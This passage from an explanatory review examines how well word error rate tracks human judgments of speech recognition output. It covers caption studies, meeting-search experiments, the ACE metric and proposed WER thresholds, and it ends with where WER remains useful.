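Diack and colleagues say that the languages in WAXAL with lower WER, such as Wolaytta and Shona, also score highest for meaning, as judged by a language model. Their published figures support this only weakly. Across the 19 languages, the rank correlation between low WER and high meaning scores is about 0.4 for their fine-tuned Gemma model. Wolaytta's WER of 43% is average. Fula has the third-highest WER, at 56%, but ties for the third-highest meaning score.

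For CER, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.7. This is likely because words in some of these languages, such as Fula and Luganda, carry as much information as several English words, so WER penalises small errors heavily, as it does in Malayalam.

For 13 of the 19 languages, the error rates and meaning scores come from different splits of the data, which may have lowered both correlations. The comparison also covers only one model, so it can't show whether WER would correctly rank several models in the same language.

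### Captions that viewers rated about the same

The caption study by Thompson and colleagues compares automatic and broadcast captions using both metrics and human ratings. The automatic captions had about half the WER, but when the captions were shown without delay, their average quality rating was only 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale (p = 0.057). The table gives the differences in standard deviations. The ACE2 metric weights each error by the importance of the word and the change in meaning, while in NER trained evaluators grade the errors.

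| Measure | Better captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| WER | Automatic | 0.86 |
| ACE2 | Automatic | 0.46 |
| NER | Broadcast | 0.25 |
| Viewers' quality ratings | Automatic | 0.13 |
| Viewers' understanding | Automatic | 0.06 |

Neither difference in viewers' ratings is statistically significant. WER greatly exaggerates the advantage of the automatic captions, and NER rates the broadcast captions as better.

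Viewers' ratings did reflect very large differences in WER. On financial programmes, WER was 9.8% for the automatic captions and 44.6% for the broadcast ones, and viewers rated the broadcast captions much lower. But they rated sports clips poorly without any matching pattern in the metrics.

Delay affected ratings more than the overall difference in WER did. Live broadcast captions typically lag 7 to 12 seconds behind the speech, and showing them with their original delay lowered their average rating from 5.09 to 3.66. A two-second delay lowered the rating of the automatic captions from 5.20 to 4.81. Under these realistic conditions, viewers clearly preferred the automatic captions. The automatic captions also had the lower WER, but WER does not measure delay, which accounted for most of the difference in ratings.

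### Combining WER with a few human ratings

Human comparisons are noisy. Thompson and colleagues collected 1,208 ratings for each type of caption at each delay setting, which was not quite enough to establish a difference of 0.10 points. Wei and Jia found that when there were few human judgments, some translation metrics picked the better system more reliably than people did.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine the two. People rate a small sample of sentences, and the metric scores these sentences and many more. With Y for human ratings and F for metric scores (for WER, its negative, so that higher is better), the estimated difference between systems A and B is

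$$\hat\delta=\overline{(Y_A-Y_B)}_{\text{rated}}+\lambda\left[\overline{(F_A-F_B)}_{\text{unrated}}-\overline{(F_A-F_B)}_{\text{rated}}\right]$$

Suppose people rate 300 sentences and put A ahead by 0.10 points. B's WER is 3 percentage points lower than A's on those sentences but only 2 points lower on the rest, so the rated sample is slightly unfavourable to A. If λ is 0.02 rating points per point of WER, the estimate rises to 0.12. WER's constant bias towards B cancels out because it appears in both WER gaps.

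When unrated sentences greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings that this method saves is about the square of the correlation between the two kinds of difference. In Meta's data, differences in WER had a correlation of 0.28 with people's choices between two transcripts, which would save only about 8% of the ratings. The best version of SemDist had a correlation of 0.39, which would save about 15%. These estimates are rough, because Meta's transcripts all came from one recogniser and Gao and colleagues tested the method on translations.

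### Searching meetings for decisions

Ratings are also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Favre, Cheung and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems*, argue that researchers should measure how well people do a realistic task with a transcript. Each of their 98 participants played a new manager at a company that makes remote controls, who had to find out what three design teams had decided. For each team, participants had 25 minutes to browse a recorded meeting of 32 to 48 minutes, using the video and a summary made of clickable transcript lines.

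Each participant worked with one summary from a human transcript and two from different recognisers. The four recognisers had average WERs of 26.8%, 28.2%, 38.9% and 49.2%. Markers compared each participant's notes with a list that two judges had drawn up without a time limit, and calculated

$$\text{score}=2\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\beta-2\gamma$$

Here α<sub>1</sub> is the number of decisions found, α<sub>2</sub> the number partly found, β the number of arguments found for or against them, and γ the number of reported decisions that nobody had made. Someone with four full decisions, two partial ones, three arguments and one false decision would score 11.

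The correlation between WER and the average score was only 0.017, and a separate statistical test found no significant effect of WER. Human transcripts didn't always lead to better scores than automatic ones.

The result is less conclusive than it sounds because three meetings with five kinds of transcript give only 15 averages to correlate. If Favre and colleagues used those, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a considerable effect is still possible. Participants could also play the video when the text was unclear, so the experiment shows that people can work around a poor transcript when they have the recording, but not that they could manage with the text alone.

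Favre and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a participant would find a given decision. WER alone predicted this very poorly. The most useful predictors were the participant, the meeting and the decision, none of which depends on the recogniser.

Results have differed for other tasks. Favre and colleagues cite a study of spoken dialogue systems by Sanders and Le, in which WER correlated strongly with whether users completed their task but had little effect on their satisfaction as long as it stayed below 35%. A dialogue system acts on the words it recognises, so an error can stop the task, whereas someone browsing a meeting can skip a garbled line.

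### Captions with the same WER

Captions with the same WER can differ greatly in usefulness. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017) illustrates this with a 20-word reference about sending information to "the lead recruiter for each of those teams". One transcript replaces "the lead recruiter" with "relief worker" and "teams" with "chains", and drops the opening word, "based". Another leaves out five short words, such as "on" and "of". Both have five errors and a WER of 25%, but a reader could recover the meaning only from the second.

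Kafle and Huenerfauth designed a metric called ACE, the predecessor of ACE2, to capture this. It gives each error an impact between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.65 on how hard the correct word is to guess from its neighbours and 0.35 on how far the error departs from its meaning. For a reference of N words and a transcript with n errors,

$$\text{ACE}=\frac{\text{highest impact of any error}}{\log N-\log n}$$

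The two transcripts have the same N and n, so only their worst errors distinguish them. ACE, where lower is better, is 0.65 for the first and 0.28 for the second.

Thirty deaf and hard-of-hearing people then rated 45 pairs of captions on a ten-level scale from "useless" to "useful", with the correct text on screen. The absolute correlation with these ratings was 0.74 for ACE and 0.11 for WER.

The experiment was bound to produce a low correlation for WER, because the two captions in each pair had the same WER and all the captions had WERs between 25% and 30%. Kafle and Huenerfauth also searched combinations of real recognition errors for one caption that ACE favoured and one that it didn't, which widened the range of ACE scores. Their significance test implies that they correlated average ratings for about 90 captions, and averaging over 30 people removes most of the noise in the ratings.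 The study is good evidence that the kind of error matters at a fixed WER, but it exaggerates how much better ACE would do than WER on ordinary captions.

The television study supports that interpretation. When WER varied naturally, ACE2 correlated with viewers' ratings at 0.631 for broadcast captions and 0.291 for automatic ones, while WER correlated at 0.687 and 0.390.

### "Good enough" and "nonsense"

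Kim and colleagues suggest that people consider transcripts with a WER of about 12% good enough and those with a WER above 50% nonsense. They took these figures from the distribution of WER within each of their four rating levels. These distributions must overlap heavily, since WER explained only 12% of the variation in ratings, so people may not find a new transcript with a WER of 12% good enough.

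The thresholds also depend on the length of the recording. Meta's recordings averaged 9.8 words, so one wrong word gives a WER of about 10%, and a 12% threshold roughly means no more than one wrong word. One wrong word in a two-word command gives a WER of 50%, and a 12% WER in a 1,000-word meeting transcript means 120 errors.

Meta's annotators were also judging usefulness to a voice assistant, on output from a single recogniser. Other settings give quite different results:

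| Material | WER | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "not throat" heard as "not so" in a patient's answer | 11.8% | Significant clinical impact |
| Automatic television captions, no delay | 17.2% | Quality 5.20 out of 7 |
| Broadcast television captions, no delay | 33.8% | Quality 5.09 out of 7 |
| Whisper on Swiss German interviews | 33–37% | Meaning 4.36 out of 5 on a sample |

With a limit of 12%, the dangerous medical transcript would pass and the other three would fail. Some of the WER in the Swiss interviews comes from valid translations, so even a limit set only for such interviews would depend on the reference transcripts.

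Grading errors by severity doesn't necessarily produce a better threshold. Regulators in Britain and Canada have adopted NER, under which captions are good at a score of 98 or more. Only 11 of the 70 broadcast clips and 4 of the 70 automatic ones reached that score, although viewers rated both types at just over 5 out of 7 when there was no delay.

### Where WER is still useful

WER is best suited to tracking one recogniser over time on the same recordings, with the same references and normalisation. Its penalties for valid alternatives stay nearly constant, so they mostly cancel out when developers compare two versions. Both versions will also transcribe many sentences identically, which reduces the random variation in the difference between their scores.

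This stops working if an update changes the system's writing style. For example, fine-tuning Whisper on Russian voice messages lowered WER against the original references but not against new ones that allowed alternative spellings. Changing the scoring software can have a similar effect. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of using recognisers to test software that cleans up noisy speech, found that text processing can considerably affect the results.

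Kafle and Huenerfauth cite earlier research arguing that WER is also a reasonable estimate of the work needed to correct a transcript by hand. If the final text must be exact, the person correcting it has to fix harmless errors as well as serious ones.

A large gap in WER is useful evidence for choosing between two recognisers if their transcripts are similar in style. A gap as small as 3.10% against 3.28% isn't enough to predict which one people would prefer. To find out whether transcripts are good enough for searching meetings or following a lecture, a team needs to test them with people doing that task, including any delay they would face in practice.
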